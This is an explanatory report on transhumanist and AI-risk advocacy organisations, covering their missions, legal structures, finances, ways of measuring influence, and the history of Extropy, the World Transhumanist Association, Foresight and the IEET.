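# Transhumanist and AI-risk advocacy organisations, their missions, methods and influence

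## What these organisations are and how their influence can be judged

Transhumanist and AI-risk advocacy organisations are mostly small non-profits that try to shape how people build, use and regulate technologies that could change the human condition. Transhumanist groups promote the use of technology to improve human bodies and minds. AI-risk organisations study or warn about catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. The oldest organisation discussed here, the Foresight Institute, dates from 1986. Several founders of AI-risk groups came out of the transhumanist circles of the 1990s, but many people who now campaign for AI laws have no interest in extending life or enhancing the brain.

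### The basic ideas

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed the present limits of body, mind and lifespan. A transhumanist would welcome not only glasses that correct poor sight but also a lens that let a healthy person see in the dark. Techno-progressives favour such enhancements provided they are safe, democratically controlled and fairly available, so they would ask who had tested the lens and who could afford it. Bioconservatives oppose enhancement on moral, religious or social grounds.

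Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work, including law, engineering and scientific research, as a calculator already does in arithmetic. The singularity is a predicted period of very fast change after machines surpass human intelligence. For example, a new phone is usually only a little better than the last one, because engineers need a year or two to design it. If machines did the designing, and each generation designed its successor faster, phones might improve as much in one year as they would in decades at today's pace.

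An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed everyone would be existential, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A flood that destroys a town is not, because people elsewhere survive and rebuild.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. A system can meet its stated target but miss the intended goal, as when a call centre is paid by the number of calls it closes and staff start hanging up on difficult customers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, point out that researchers disagree on what the word covers. AI safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control. People in AI ethics, who work on present harms such as discrimination, treat it as a problem of justice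 and ask whose goals the system serves. The two camps also seldom work together. In a sample of 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The exact figure may be imprecise because they sorted the papers partly by keyword, but a gap that wide means that a group can be respected in one camp and have no influence in the other.

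Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. An effective altruist with £1,000 to give would compare how many lives it would save if spent on malaria nets or put towards a hospital scanner, and choose the option that saves more. Some members apply the same arithmetic to human extinction, where even a small change in the odds affects billions of lives. The movement has become a large source of funding for AI-risk work.

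### What the organisations do, and what the law allows

Organisations in this field have similar mission statements, so their daily work is a better guide to how they differ. The Extropy Institute and Humanity+ promoted human enhancement. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) argues for enhancement under democratic regulation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) became known for mathematical work on how an ideal reasoning machine would behave, while the Future of Humanity Institute did university research at Oxford. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) brings people together and funds them. Grantable, a database of grant-makers, lists twelve FLI grants in 2024, worth $6.3 million in total. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund works on legislation. PauseAI and ControlAI both run public campaigns, and ControlAI also briefs legislators.

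Organisations also change their work without changing their purpose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has moved from doing mathematics to arguing publicly for a halt in AI development. The mission on its *Form 990* (2025), the tax return for 2024, fits both activities: "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact".

An organisation's legal form limits its methods more firmly than its mission does. Most of the American research and education organisations in this report are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charities may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates for public office.

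Charities that choose the tax authority's spending test have a numerical limit on lobbying. They may spend on it up to 20% of the first $500,000 of their yearly charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page of data from tax filings, lists MIRI's 2024 expenses as $6.5 million, which would allow roughly $475,000 of lobbying under this test. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists FLI's expenses as $17.4 million, just enough to reach the ceiling. Research and general public education do not count as lobbying, which is one reason these groups do so much of both.

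A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit and do some electoral work, as long as that is not its main activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction. Some groups therefore run both a charity and a 501(c)(4). The Center for AI Safety is a charity, and its sister organisation, the Action Fund, is a 501(c)(4). Siviq, a site that profiles non-profits, describes the Action Fund as promoting federal and state policies against large-scale AI risks.

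A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must disclose its donors and may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Non-profits and super PACs can work alongside each other. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit, Public First Action, whose network includes separate committees for Democrats and Republicans. A charity can explain why AI needs rules, a 501(c)(4) can lobby for a particular bill, and a super PAC can campaign against the legislators who voted against it. ControlAI is British and PauseAI began in the Netherlands, so different rules apply to their work in those countries.

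### Twelve organisations compared

Most larger American non-profits file a public Form 990 each year. An organisation with revenue under $50,000 need only send the tax authority an electronic postcard, so there is little public financial information about the smallest groups. Several sites republish the larger groups' data. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* covers METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Lucidodata's *Center for AI Safety Inc* covers the Center for AI Safety, and Cause IQ has the Action Fund's return for 2023.

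| Organisation | Founding year | Mission | Main audience | Main method | Annual revenue (year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | 1986 | Advance nanotechnology and other powerful technologies for the common good | Scientists and technologists | Conferences, prizes, grants | – |
| Extropy Institute | Early 1990s (closed 2006) | Spread an optimistic transhumanist philosophy | Technologists and futurists | Journal, mailing list, conferences | – |
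| Humanity+ | 1998, as the World Transhumanist Association | Ethical use of technology to extend human abilities | Transhumanists and the public | Membership, conferences, publications | – |
| MIRI | 2000, as the Singularity Institute | "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact" | AI researchers, later governments and the public | Mathematical research, later public argument | $1.5m (2024), ProPublica |
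| IEET | 2004 | Enhancement that is safe and open to all | Academics and policy-makers | Essays, reports, conferences | – |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 (closed 2024) | Study the largest questions about humanity's future | Academics and governments | University research | Part of Oxford University |
| FLI | 2014 | Steer powerful technology towards benefit and away from large-scale risk | Researchers, lawmakers, the public | Open letters, grants, policy work | $21.3m (2024), ProPublica |
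| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | "to reduce societal-scale risks associated with artificial intelligence" | Researchers and the press | Research, training, public statements | $10.2m (2024), Lucidodata |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2023 | Policies that "reduce societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence" | US federal and state lawmakers | Lobbying | $0.7m (2023), Cause IQ |
| METR | 2023, as an independent body | Measure whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm | AI companies and governments | Tests of AI models | $13.6m (2024), ProPublica |
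| PauseAI | 2023 | Pause work on the most powerful AI until it is safe | The public and lawmakers | Protests, volunteer lobbying | – |
| ControlAI | 2023 | Prevent the development of superintelligence | Legislators and the public | Briefings, media campaigns | – |

Quotation marks show wording from filings and published profiles; the other missions are paraphrases. A dash stands for a missing figure, not for zero.

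Spending is a better guide than revenue to how much a group does in a given year, though neither measures influence. Revenue can change sharply from year to year. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took in $482,479 in 2020 and $549.5 million in 2021. According to its *Finances* page, the programmer Vitalik Buterin made a large unconditional donation that year. In 2022 a $90 million loss on the sale of assets brought FLI's revenue to minus $85.6 million, but it spent $379 million. It did little fundraising in 2025 and says it covered the gap between spending and revenue from funds that work as an endowment. MIRI raised $25.6 million in 2021 and has since paid for part of its work from the reserve, so in 2024 it spent more than four times its revenue.

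### Measures of influence

The standard starting point for sociologists who study protest is William Gamson's study of 53 American challenging groups active between 1800 and 1945. Gamson used two measures. The first, acceptance, is whether a group's opponents come to treat it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests. The second, new advantages, is whether the people the group acts for gain something during the challenge or soon after it. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998) reviews these measures and the research that followed.

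The two measures, acceptance and advantages, combine to give four outcomes. A group that wins both has had a full response. Winning advantages without acceptance is called preemption, as when ministers pass a group's main demand but still refuse to meet with the group. Winning acceptance without advantages is called co-optation, as when a group's director sits on every government panel but no rules change. A group that wins neither has collapsed.

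The scheme fits transhumanists and AI-risk groups imperfectly. A union has members whose wages an observer can check, whereas these organisations often claim to act for everyone, including people not yet born. Many of them also aim at ideas and careers long before they aim at a statute. *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* makes the general objection that a focus on policy alone misses shifts in power, culture and public language. Giugni describes a finer scale by Paul Schumaker, with five criteria for a government's response to a movement: access, agenda, policy, output and impact. A similar ladder, widened to take in ideas and careers, suits the organisations here better:

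1. Attention. Journalists, officials or researchers notice the group's claims. Press coverage and invitations to hearings are the usual evidence.
2. Vocabulary. Outsiders adopt the group's terms and its way of posing the problem, for instance when "existential risk" turns up in a government paper whose writers have no tie to the group.
3. People and institutions. Research centres, jobs or government offices exist that would not otherwise exist. Grant records and staff histories can show this.
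4. Text of law. A statute or regulation contains something the group drafted or demanded, or leaves out something it fought. Blocking a harmful rule counts too.
5. Outcomes. Behaviour changes in the intended direction: a company delays a dangerous model, or patients get a therapy that regulators used to forbid.

Groups can skip levels of influence, and success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Results at higher levels matter more but have more possible causes, so credit is harder to assign. AI-risk groups face a particular difficulty at the highest level because their main aim is to prevent a catastrophe, and a year without one looks the same whether they prevented it or the danger never existed.

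### The attribution problem

In a hypothetical legislature of 400 members, a group briefs 100 of them on the dangers of AI in hospitals, and 30 sign its statement. Two months later, a faulty AI system shuts down the ventilators in a large hospital. The story leads the news for a week. A bill on medical AI passes by 220 votes to 180, and the group's director claims credit for it.

The 30 signatures are weak evidence of influence. The group probably briefed the legislators most likely to listen, and all 30 signers may have already wanted a bill. The vote is more informative. Suppose 70 of the 100 briefed members (70%) voted yes, compared with 150 of the other 300 (50%). If the briefings caused that whole gap, they added 20 votes, and without them the bill would have tied at 200 and failed.

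Suppose that a newspaper had polled the chamber before the briefings and found 50 of the 100 in favour, along with 90 of the other 300. Support then rose by 20 points among both the briefed members (from 50% to 70%) and the rest (from 30% to 50%). Everyone heard about the accident, so it can account for the entire rise, and the best estimate of the briefings' effect on votes is zero. If the poll had instead found only 30 of the 100 in favour, support among briefed members would have risen by 40 points. Half of that rise, or 20 votes, would then seem to be due to the group's briefings.

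This comparison assumes that briefed and unbriefed members would have reacted to the accident in the same way. They might not have, since people who already worry about AI may take such news harder. A group with 100 briefing slots and 200 willing listeners could remove much of the doubt by drawing lots. Failing that, the most useful evidence would be:

- a dated draft from before the accident, with unusual wording that reappears in the bill
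- a comparable legislature that saw the same news but had no such group at work
- earlier accidents of similar size, and whether any bill followed them
- accounts from the officials who wrote the bill, preferably people with no reason to flatter the group

Even with good evidence, credit may not divide neatly. The accident may have created the demand for a law while the group had the only draft ready. In that case the bill needed both, and it makes little sense to assign each a percentage. Giugni presents a scheme by Charles Tilly that allows for this by separating the effects of a movement's actions, the effects of outside events, and the joint effects of the two.

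Researchers disagree about how much weight outside events usually deserve. Gamson found that centralised, undivided groups with a single issue did better, which suggests that a group's own choices matter. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data and concluded that organisation and tactics had no effect on success, and that broad national crises mattered most. If Goldstone is right, the hospital accident is the main explanation. Other reanalyses supported Gamson at least in part, so neither view is a safe default for AI.

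Gage credits two committees hostile to AI-industry money, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, with defeating all eleven of their targets in the US midterms of November 2026 (ten people, since both committees targeted Senator Jon Husted). Most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the committees' money is hard to separate from the national swing to Democrats. A fairer test would compare the targeted Republicans with Republicans in similar seats whom neither committee attacked.

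## The first transhumanist organisations, 1986 to 2008

Transhumanist ideas circulated for decades before anyone built an organisation around them. The biologist Julian Huxley suggested the word "transhumanism" in 1957. By the 1980s enthusiasts had formed separate clubs for life extension, space colonies and cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) describes these clubs as having little contact and no shared worldview. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded one of the three organisations that changed this, so his history is an insider's account.

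### The Foresight Institute and molecular machines

The American engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. It was the first full-length book on molecular manufacturing, the building of objects by putting each molecule in a chosen place. Drexler's central device was the assembler, a microscopic, computer-controlled robotic arm that would hold a reactive molecule against a workpiece until the two bonded, then repeat with the next molecule. Living cells contain a natural equivalent, the ribosome, which joins amino acids into proteins in the order that the genes specify. An assembler that could build almost any stable structure could also build a copy of itself, so one machine might soon become billions.

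Such machines might clear pollution from the air and tumours from the body. They might also mass-produce weapons, or copy themselves without limit and consume the living world, an accident known as grey goo. Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare for both the benefits and the dangers. Many early members came from the L5 Society, a group that wanted to settle space.

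Foresight aimed most of its work at scientists. It held conferences, and in 1993 it began awarding a prize in memory of the physicist Richard Feynman, who had discussed engineering at the scale of atoms in a 1959 talk. It also offers $250,000 to the first people to build both a nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale device that adds 8-bit numbers. Its safety guidelines dealt with self-copying machines. Bostrom (2003) drew on Foresight's work to argue that fairly simple precautions could make accidental grey goo extremely unlikely. He thought self-copying machines designed as weapons were a much more serious threat.

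### The Extropy Institute

Max More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and moved to Los Angeles in 1987 to take a doctorate in philosophy. He chose the surname More as a reminder to keep improving. In 1988 he and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine. Bostrom dates their founding of the Extropy Institute to 1992. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. More developed the idea into extropianism, an optimistic and largely libertarian form of transhumanism.

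The institute held conferences, but Bostrom thinks its email list mattered more. In the mid-1990s someone who wanted to discuss uploading (scanning a brain in enough detail to run the mind as software) might not know anyone else interested in it. The list put such people in touch. Its regulars included the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later started the Singularity Institute, also argued there as a teenager.

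The extropians won press attention, but not much respect. The Observer (1995) visited a crowded apartment in Culver City, California, and found programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) traced the movement to the self-help therapies of the 1970s and the economic individualism and gym culture of the 1980s. Its list of extropian hopes ended with "an end to the evils of big government and cellulite".

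### The World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in humans and animals, founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998. They wanted a respectable body for transhumanists of all political views, free of the cultishness that critics saw in earlier groups. Bostrom (1998) announced a first version of the *Transhumanist Declaration* that April, and more than fifty people commented on drafts of a longer *Transhumanist FAQ*. The association also started an academic journal and held a yearly conference, TransVision.

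The WTA was a loose network until 2001, when James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, became its secretary. It then adopted a constitution with an elected board and registered as a non-profit. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and volunteers did all the work. The organisers of the 2007 conference in Chicago invited the actors William Shatner and Ed Begley Jr. to give keynote talks. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Who Has the Words of Eternal Life* (2007), a critical notice, treated the invitations as an attempt to go mainstream.

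The board occasionally took positions on policy. *Should Machines One Day Be Given the Right to Vote* (2005), a sceptical item in the religious magazine First Things, records one from March 2005. In it, the board supported more capable AI but wanted adequate safeguards on any system powerful enough to be dangerous. It added that a sentient AI would deserve moral consideration.

### The Principles of Extropy and the Transhumanist Declaration

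More revised his principles repeatedly. The last main version, from More (2003), in *Principles of Extropy*, has seven:

1. Perpetual progress. Keep removing limits on intelligence, lifespan and development, including political and cultural limits.
2. Self-transformation. Improve one's own body, mind and character, with technology where it helps.
3. Practical optimism. Act on positive expectations instead of waiting for God or the state to solve problems.
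4. Intelligent technology. Use science to overcome harmful limits that come from biology, culture and environment.
5. Open society. Protect free speech, experiment and the rule of law, and spread power widely.
6. Self-direction. Each person decides how to change, or whether to change at all, and answers for the results.
7. Rational thinking. Prefer reason and evidence to dogma.

The Declaration had 22 original authors, among them More and Morrow as well as Bostrom and Pearce. Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Transhumanist Declaration*, give the eight points that the association's board adopted in March 2009:

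1. Technology will affect humanity profoundly, and people may overcome ageing, mental limits, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth.
2. Humanity has not yet realised most of its potential.
3. New technologies carry serious risks, including the loss of most or all of what people value.
4. Researchers should study these prospects, and societies need places to debate them and the means to carry out decisions.
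5. Reducing existential risk, preserving life and health, relieving grave suffering and improving foresight deserve urgent priority and heavy funding.
6. Policy-makers should weigh opportunities and risks, respect individual rights, and show solidarity with people everywhere and with future generations.
7. The well-being of all sentient beings matters, including animals and any future artificial minds.
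8. Individuals should have wide choice over enhancement, life extension, reproduction and cryonics.

More's document is mainly a philosophy for living, whereas the Declaration is closer to a political platform. The contrast was sharper in the 1990s, as More's earlier text, *The Extropian Principles* (1996), shows.

| | Extropian Principles, 1996 | Principles of Extropy, 2003 | Transhumanist Declaration, 2009 |
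|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | The free market is the model of a good social order | Voluntary exchange is best, but no economic system is an end in itself | No position |
| The state | Society is moving beyond democracy to power shared among independent agents | Rule of law, with suspicion of coercive solutions | Policy should follow a "responsible and inclusive moral vision" |
| Equality | Nothing on who can afford enhancement | The same laws for rulers and ruled; nothing on who can afford enhancement | Solidarity with all people, but no promise of equal access |
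| Risk | Individuals judge their own risks; prophecies of doom are irresponsible | Individuals judge their own risks; powerful technologies call for care | Existential risk is an urgent public priority |

More softened his language between the two versions. In 1996 he credited "the market price system" with encouraging conservation and innovation. In 2003 the same sentence began with "an effective economic system". The largest change came in October 1998, when More told the email list in *Extropian Principles 3.0* that he had replaced the principle of Spontaneous Order with Open Society (More, 1998). Spontaneous Order was the free-market principle, which held that useful institutions grow out of voluntary dealings without a planner.

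The WTA's FAQ went further on equality than its Declaration. In the FAQ, Bostrom conceded that only the wealthiest might afford early intelligence enhancement, which would make them cleverer and then richer still. He opposed banning such enhancement, but if a society found the resulting gap unacceptable, he recommended progressive taxation and public services, including genetic enhancements paid for through social security. No extropian text of the period contains a similar proposal. The association still avoided party politics. The *Déclaration transhumaniste* (2002), a French translation of an earlier version of the Declaration, states that transhumanism supports no politician, party or political programme. The 2009 version lacks that clause.

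### The proactionary principle

Regulators often rely on the precautionary principle. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners agreed on a strong form of it at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998. Under their version, people should take precautions against an activity that threatens health or the environment even before science has settled cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity must show that it is safe. Max More published a rival, the proactionary principle, in 2004. He started from the value of the freedom to innovate and put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They must rely on the best available science instead of public fears, keep restrictions proportionate to the likely harm, and count the benefits lost by waiting.

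A hypothetical gene edit shows how much the two can differ. Suppose doctors could edit embryos to give children low cholesterol for life, and parents chose this for 100,000 children a year. The edit would prevent 2,000 early deaths in each year's group, but it might also have a hidden defect that appeared only at age 40 and killed 30% of those who carried it.

Under the precautionary principle, the clinic must first show that there is no such defect, which would keep the edit off the market for 40 years. Under the proactionary principle, the regulator must show that a ban would do more good than harm. After 40 years the edit would have prevented 80,000 deaths, while the defect, if it existed, would kill 1.2 million people. The edit looks worthwhile if the chance of a defect is 1%, because the expected loss is 12,000 lives, but not if the chance is 10% and the expected loss is 120,000. The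 answer changes at about 7%. Nobody can measure that probability in advance, so neither side can prove its case, and the result depends on which side has the burden of proof. The example also exposes a gap in More's approach, because he defended the right of adults to experiment on themselves and an embryo cannot consent to the edit.

Some risks are worse than others because nobody would survive to correct the mistake. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued in 2000 that researchers should give up nanotechnology, robotics and genetic engineering. Bostrom replied that a worldwide ban was unrealistic and might leave the field to the least scrupulous. He preferred to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that defences against nanoweapons, for example, came before the weapons. He also thought it would be too optimistic to put the chance of an existential disaster below 20%, though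 he admitted that any such figure was partly subjective. He thought it mattered more to get the benefits of technology at all than to get them in the best possible form, which is hard to reconcile with a principle that counts every delay as a loss.

### The members and their politics

The WTA surveyed its members' politics in 2003 and 2005. In *Politics of the WTA*, Hughes (2006) posted the results to the extropians' email list to answer a complaint that the association was socialist. By his own grouping of the answers, 23% chose one of five libertarian labels in 2003, from "European liberal" to "anarcho-capitalist", and 14% chose a socialist, communist or left-anarchist label. In 2005 the figures were 22% and 17%. Progressives, greens and social democrats made up 15% in 2003 and 16% in 2005.

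*H+ and Religion* (Hughes 2007) reports that more than 1,100 members answered the two surveys, and dates the first to 2004. About 45% of the membership lived in the United States. Members chose whether to reply, and those who enjoy arguing about politics may have been the most likely to do so. Suppose that all 1,100 were different people, that 22% of them were libertarians, and that the association had 3,000 members. If 40% of the 1,900 who did not reply were libertarians, the true share was 33%. If only 10% were, it was 14%. The surveys do show that the association had many libertarian and many socialist members, but not which group was larger. A shift of one to three points between surveys is not evidence that the membership changed.

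The surveys also covered religious belief. The association was officially naturalistic. Bostrom saw no hard evidence for supernatural forces, but he thought some kinds of religion were compatible with transhumanism. A group of Latter-day Saints saw their faith as compatible with it, and in 2006 they founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association, which became a WTA affiliate.

In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes blamed much of the transhumanist movement's early politics on "elitist, male, American libertarianism", which he thought had no good answer to worries about safety and fairness. Libertarians and left-liberals fought over the WTA's direction in 2004, and it ended up leaning centre-left. That year Hughes and Bostrom also set up a separate think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which became the home of the movement's democratic wing.

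### The bioconservative attack

The best-known attack came from Francis Fukuyama, an American political theorist, who called transhumanism "the world's most dangerous idea" in 2004. In Bostrom's summary, Fukuyama argues that all humans share a quality he named Factor X, which nobody can fully define, and that liberal democracy depends on it because it gives everyone equal dignity and equal rights. If some people altered themselves enough to lose Factor X or to claim something better, the reason for treating everyone as equals would disappear. The lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi feared that unenhanced humans and posthumans might enslave or kill one another, and they wanted the law to treat inheritable genetic modification as a crime against humanity.

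Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, worried that mastery over human nature might take the meaning out of ordinary things such as sex, work and the stages of life. He also believed that widespread disgust at a practice can be a sign of wisdom that people cannot put into words.

Transhumanists answered that healthier, cleverer or longer-lived people would have no obvious reason to enslave anyone. Bostrom proposed a wider idea of dignity that posthumans could share with humans. People already have equal rights despite enormous differences in intelligence and strength, so those rights cannot depend on equal abilities. Fukuyama could accept this and still worry, since a legal right is less useful to people who cannot compete for jobs or office. The transhumanist reply to that worry depends on wide access to enhancements. Bostrom noted that vaccines and penicillin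 had reached millions of poor people as prices fell. But while a vaccine is just as useful to someone who gets it ten years late, an enhancement that helps its owner outcompete others could do lasting damage in those ten years. Bostrom's proposal for public funding is a better answer, though it requires a government willing to pay for it.

Opposition also came from the left. The Center for Genetics and Society, a progressive group in California, campaigned against inheritable genetic modification. After the WTA released its third member survey in January 2008, the Center's Reynolds (2008) noted in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* that 90% of respondents were men and that almost a third expected new technologies to cause abrupt, cataclysmic social change by 2040. Reynolds concluded that many members seemed happy to promote technologies they expected to end badly. The figure on men was a fair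 criticism of an association that claimed to speak for humanity. The charge of nihilism was weaker, because someone who expects a cataclysm may join to prevent it, and reducing existential risk was part of the association's stated purpose.

### Influence on American science policy

Bioconservatives had better access to power in these years. Kass ran a presidential council, and Fukuyama sat on it. The transhumanists' best claim to policy influence is in nanotechnology. Drexler testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1992, and Peterson spoke to the House Science Committee in 2003. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and in December 2003 President Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years.

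Drexler's book had made "nanotechnology" a familiar word, but most of the funding went to materials science and very small devices, not to assemblers. Bostrom acknowledged that little of the research fitted Drexler's vision and that mainstream researchers wanted to distance themselves from him. In a published exchange with Drexler in 2003, the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that assemblers were impossible. He said their fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too thick to work in such a small space and would stick to whatever they picked up. Drexler replied that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules without any such fingers. Bostrom, who sympathised with Drexler, wrote that no published critique had found a significant flaw in his reasoning, though this did not show that assemblers could be built.

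The wording of the 2003 law also suggests this. An earlier House version called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final text replaced "molecular manufacturing" with "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists already accepted, in which molecules arrange themselves. Foresight had helped to create the excitement that made a large programme attractive, but it lost the argument over what the programme was for. It shares the credit for building support with Smalley himself, who lobbied for the initiative, and with Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, who spent years promoting it inside the government.

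Roco also co-edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), the official document that came closest to transhumanism. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored it. It discusses how nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science might together improve human bodies and minds, for instance through direct connections between brains and machines. The other editor, William Sims Bainbridge, was a sociologist at the foundation who wrote sympathetically about transhumanism and in 2005 published an article in the journal the WTA had started.

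Bainbridge's role shows that a sympathiser could get human enhancement into a government report, but it is weak evidence that the WTA was responsible, because he was already working at the foundation when the WTA was formed. No programme on the scale of the nanotechnology initiative followed. The report's clearest effect may have been in Europe, where an expert group advising the European Commission responded in 2004 with a plan to use the same technologies for social needs instead of individual enhancement.

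### The end of the Extropy Institute

The Extropy Institute's board closed it in 2006, describing its mission as "essentially completed". Nobody had achieved the unlimited lifespan in More's principles, so the board must have meant the spread of ideas. That claim was defensible, since More's later Humanity+ essay, *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, presents the principles as the first comprehensive statement of transhumanism, and by 2006 the larger WTA was promoting most of the same ideas. According to Hughes, the institute was by then a WTA affiliate. More and his wife Natasha Vita-More, the institute's president, were the WTA's honorary vice-chairs. Donors and volunteers had little reason to support both bodies, which probably contributed to the closure as much as the completed mission did.

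According to More, the institute's real effect came through what its members did later, and his most striking example is Bitcoin. The personal links are strong. Finney wrote about electronic cash in *Extropy* in 1993 and received the first Bitcoin payment in January 2009. Wei Dai, another subscriber to the list, proposed a digital currency called b-money in 1998, and the paper that introduced Bitcoin cites it. But Finney and Dai also belonged to the cypherpunks, a group of privacy activists who had their own email list and a much more direct interest in untraceable money. Bitcoin's inventor has never come forward, so nobody can ask which discussions mattered. The extropians gave the idea an early audience, but Bitcoin could well have appeared without them.

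Hanson is a better example for More, because a dated text in the institute's own magazine led directly to his later work. In 1994 he published an essay in *Extropy* on what would happen to an economy if uploading came before other forms of advanced AI, and in 2016 he expanded the idea into a book, *The Age of Em*. Sandberg went from the email list to a research career at Oxford. People who met through the institute took its questions into universities and AI research, and critics of AI safety have since used this history to criticise the field.

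### Humanity+ and Foresight in 2026

The WTA began using the name Humanity+ in 2008. It remains an educational non-profit with much the same mission, and Vita-More is its executive director.

Foresight has moved further from its origins in nanotechnology, which is now one of several fields it covers, along with longevity, neurotechnology, space and the use of AI for science and safety. It is based in San Francisco and led by Allison Duettmann. It runs a one-year fellowship for researchers who keep their existing jobs, a podcast, and an annual conference called Vision Weekend. It still awards the Feynman prizes.

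## Techno-progressive advocacy and the IEET, 2002 to 2026

James Hughes, the World Transhumanist Association's secretary, wanted transhumanists to defend the welfare state as firmly as they defended the right to alter one's own body. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* cites an early 2002 poll of the extropians' email list in which 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists, so few extropians were likely to join him. Hughes first called his alternative "democratic transhumanism". He and his allies later switched to "technoprogressive", which he described in an interview on the IEET's website as more elegant. The newer term also covers people who would not call themselves transhumanists.

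### The case for democratic transhumanism

Hughes (2002), in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, made the argument in an essay, and two years later he expanded it into a book, *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). In outline it runs:

1. People are generally happier when they have rational control over the natural and social forces in their lives. They may therefore use technology to change their own bodies and minds.
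2. If the market alone distributes enhancements, the rich will have healthier, cleverer and longer-lived children than everyone else.
3. The market cannot make the most dangerous technologies safe either. No insurance policy could cover the accidental destruction of the biosphere.
4. Voters who fear unsafe or unequal technology will support bans unless a government offers them credible regulation.
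5. So a democratic state should test enhancements for safety and effectiveness, and pay for everyone to have access to them through national health insurance.

Libertarian transhumanists already accepted the first premise, and Hughes aimed the next three at them. He also accused them of inconsistency, because many followed the economist Friedrich Hayek in trusting markets that evolved without a designer, yet wanted to replace what evolved in the human body with something designed. This objection applies to libertarians who admire markets for being natural, but not to those who admire them because prices carry information that no planner could collect.

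Hughes made a different argument to the left. Socialists had been enthusiastic about machinery until the Second World War, when Nazi eugenics and the atomic bomb changed their minds, and the environmental movement later deepened their suspicion. He thought they now blamed technologies for harms caused by whoever controlled them. If biotechnology is suspect because capitalists produce it, so is every other modern technology. He also looked for allies among people who already wanted control over their own bodies, including campaigners for abortion rights, gay and transgender people, and opponents of drug laws. At a transhumanist conference in 2003, the transgender activist Vanessa Foster told a mostly straight, male audience that transsexuals were the first transhumanists.

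The case for universal access depends on the kind of enhancement. Suppose a gene treatment costs $40,000 and raises a child's lifetime earnings by $200,000. Rich parents will buy it, but poor parents can't, because no bank lends against a child's future earnings. Hughes's policy works well in this case, because a government that taxed earnings at 25% could buy the treatment for every child and eventually collect $50,000 for each $40,000 it spent (ignoring interest).

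If the treatment only helps a child beat other children to a fixed number of good jobs, then once everyone has it, nobody is ahead, and the country has spent $40,000 per child for no gain. A ban would be just as fair and much cheaper, which is the bioconservative conclusion. Hughes's argument is therefore strongest for things like resistance to disease, which are worth having even when everyone else has them. Intelligence is a mixed case, since a cleverer population might cure more diseases but also compete harder for the same university places.

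### The libertarian reply

Ronald Bailey gave the libertarian answer in *Trans-Human Expressway*, his review of *Citizen Cyborg* for Reason. He agreed that the politics of the new century would set transhumanists against bioconservatives, and he liked Hughes's account of the technology. His main objection was to putting its use to a vote. He thought a majority should not choose people's genes, just as it should not choose their sexual partners. Liberal democracies began by taking religious questions out of politics, and Bailey thought decisions about birth, death and the meaning of life belonged in the same private sphere.

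Bailey had practical objections too. He pointed out that government programmes, not companies, had sterilised tens of thousands of Americans in the name of eugenics. Hughes wanted the United Nations to have a standing army, the power to tax and agencies to regulate dangerous technologies, but the UN had just asked its members to ban forms of human cloning that offend human dignity. Bailey also complained that Hughes was keen to redistribute wealth but said little about how people create it. He noted Hughes's concession in the book that if the rich got more enhancements at first, "it's probably still good for the rest of us in the long term", because early buyers would pay for cheaper and better versions.

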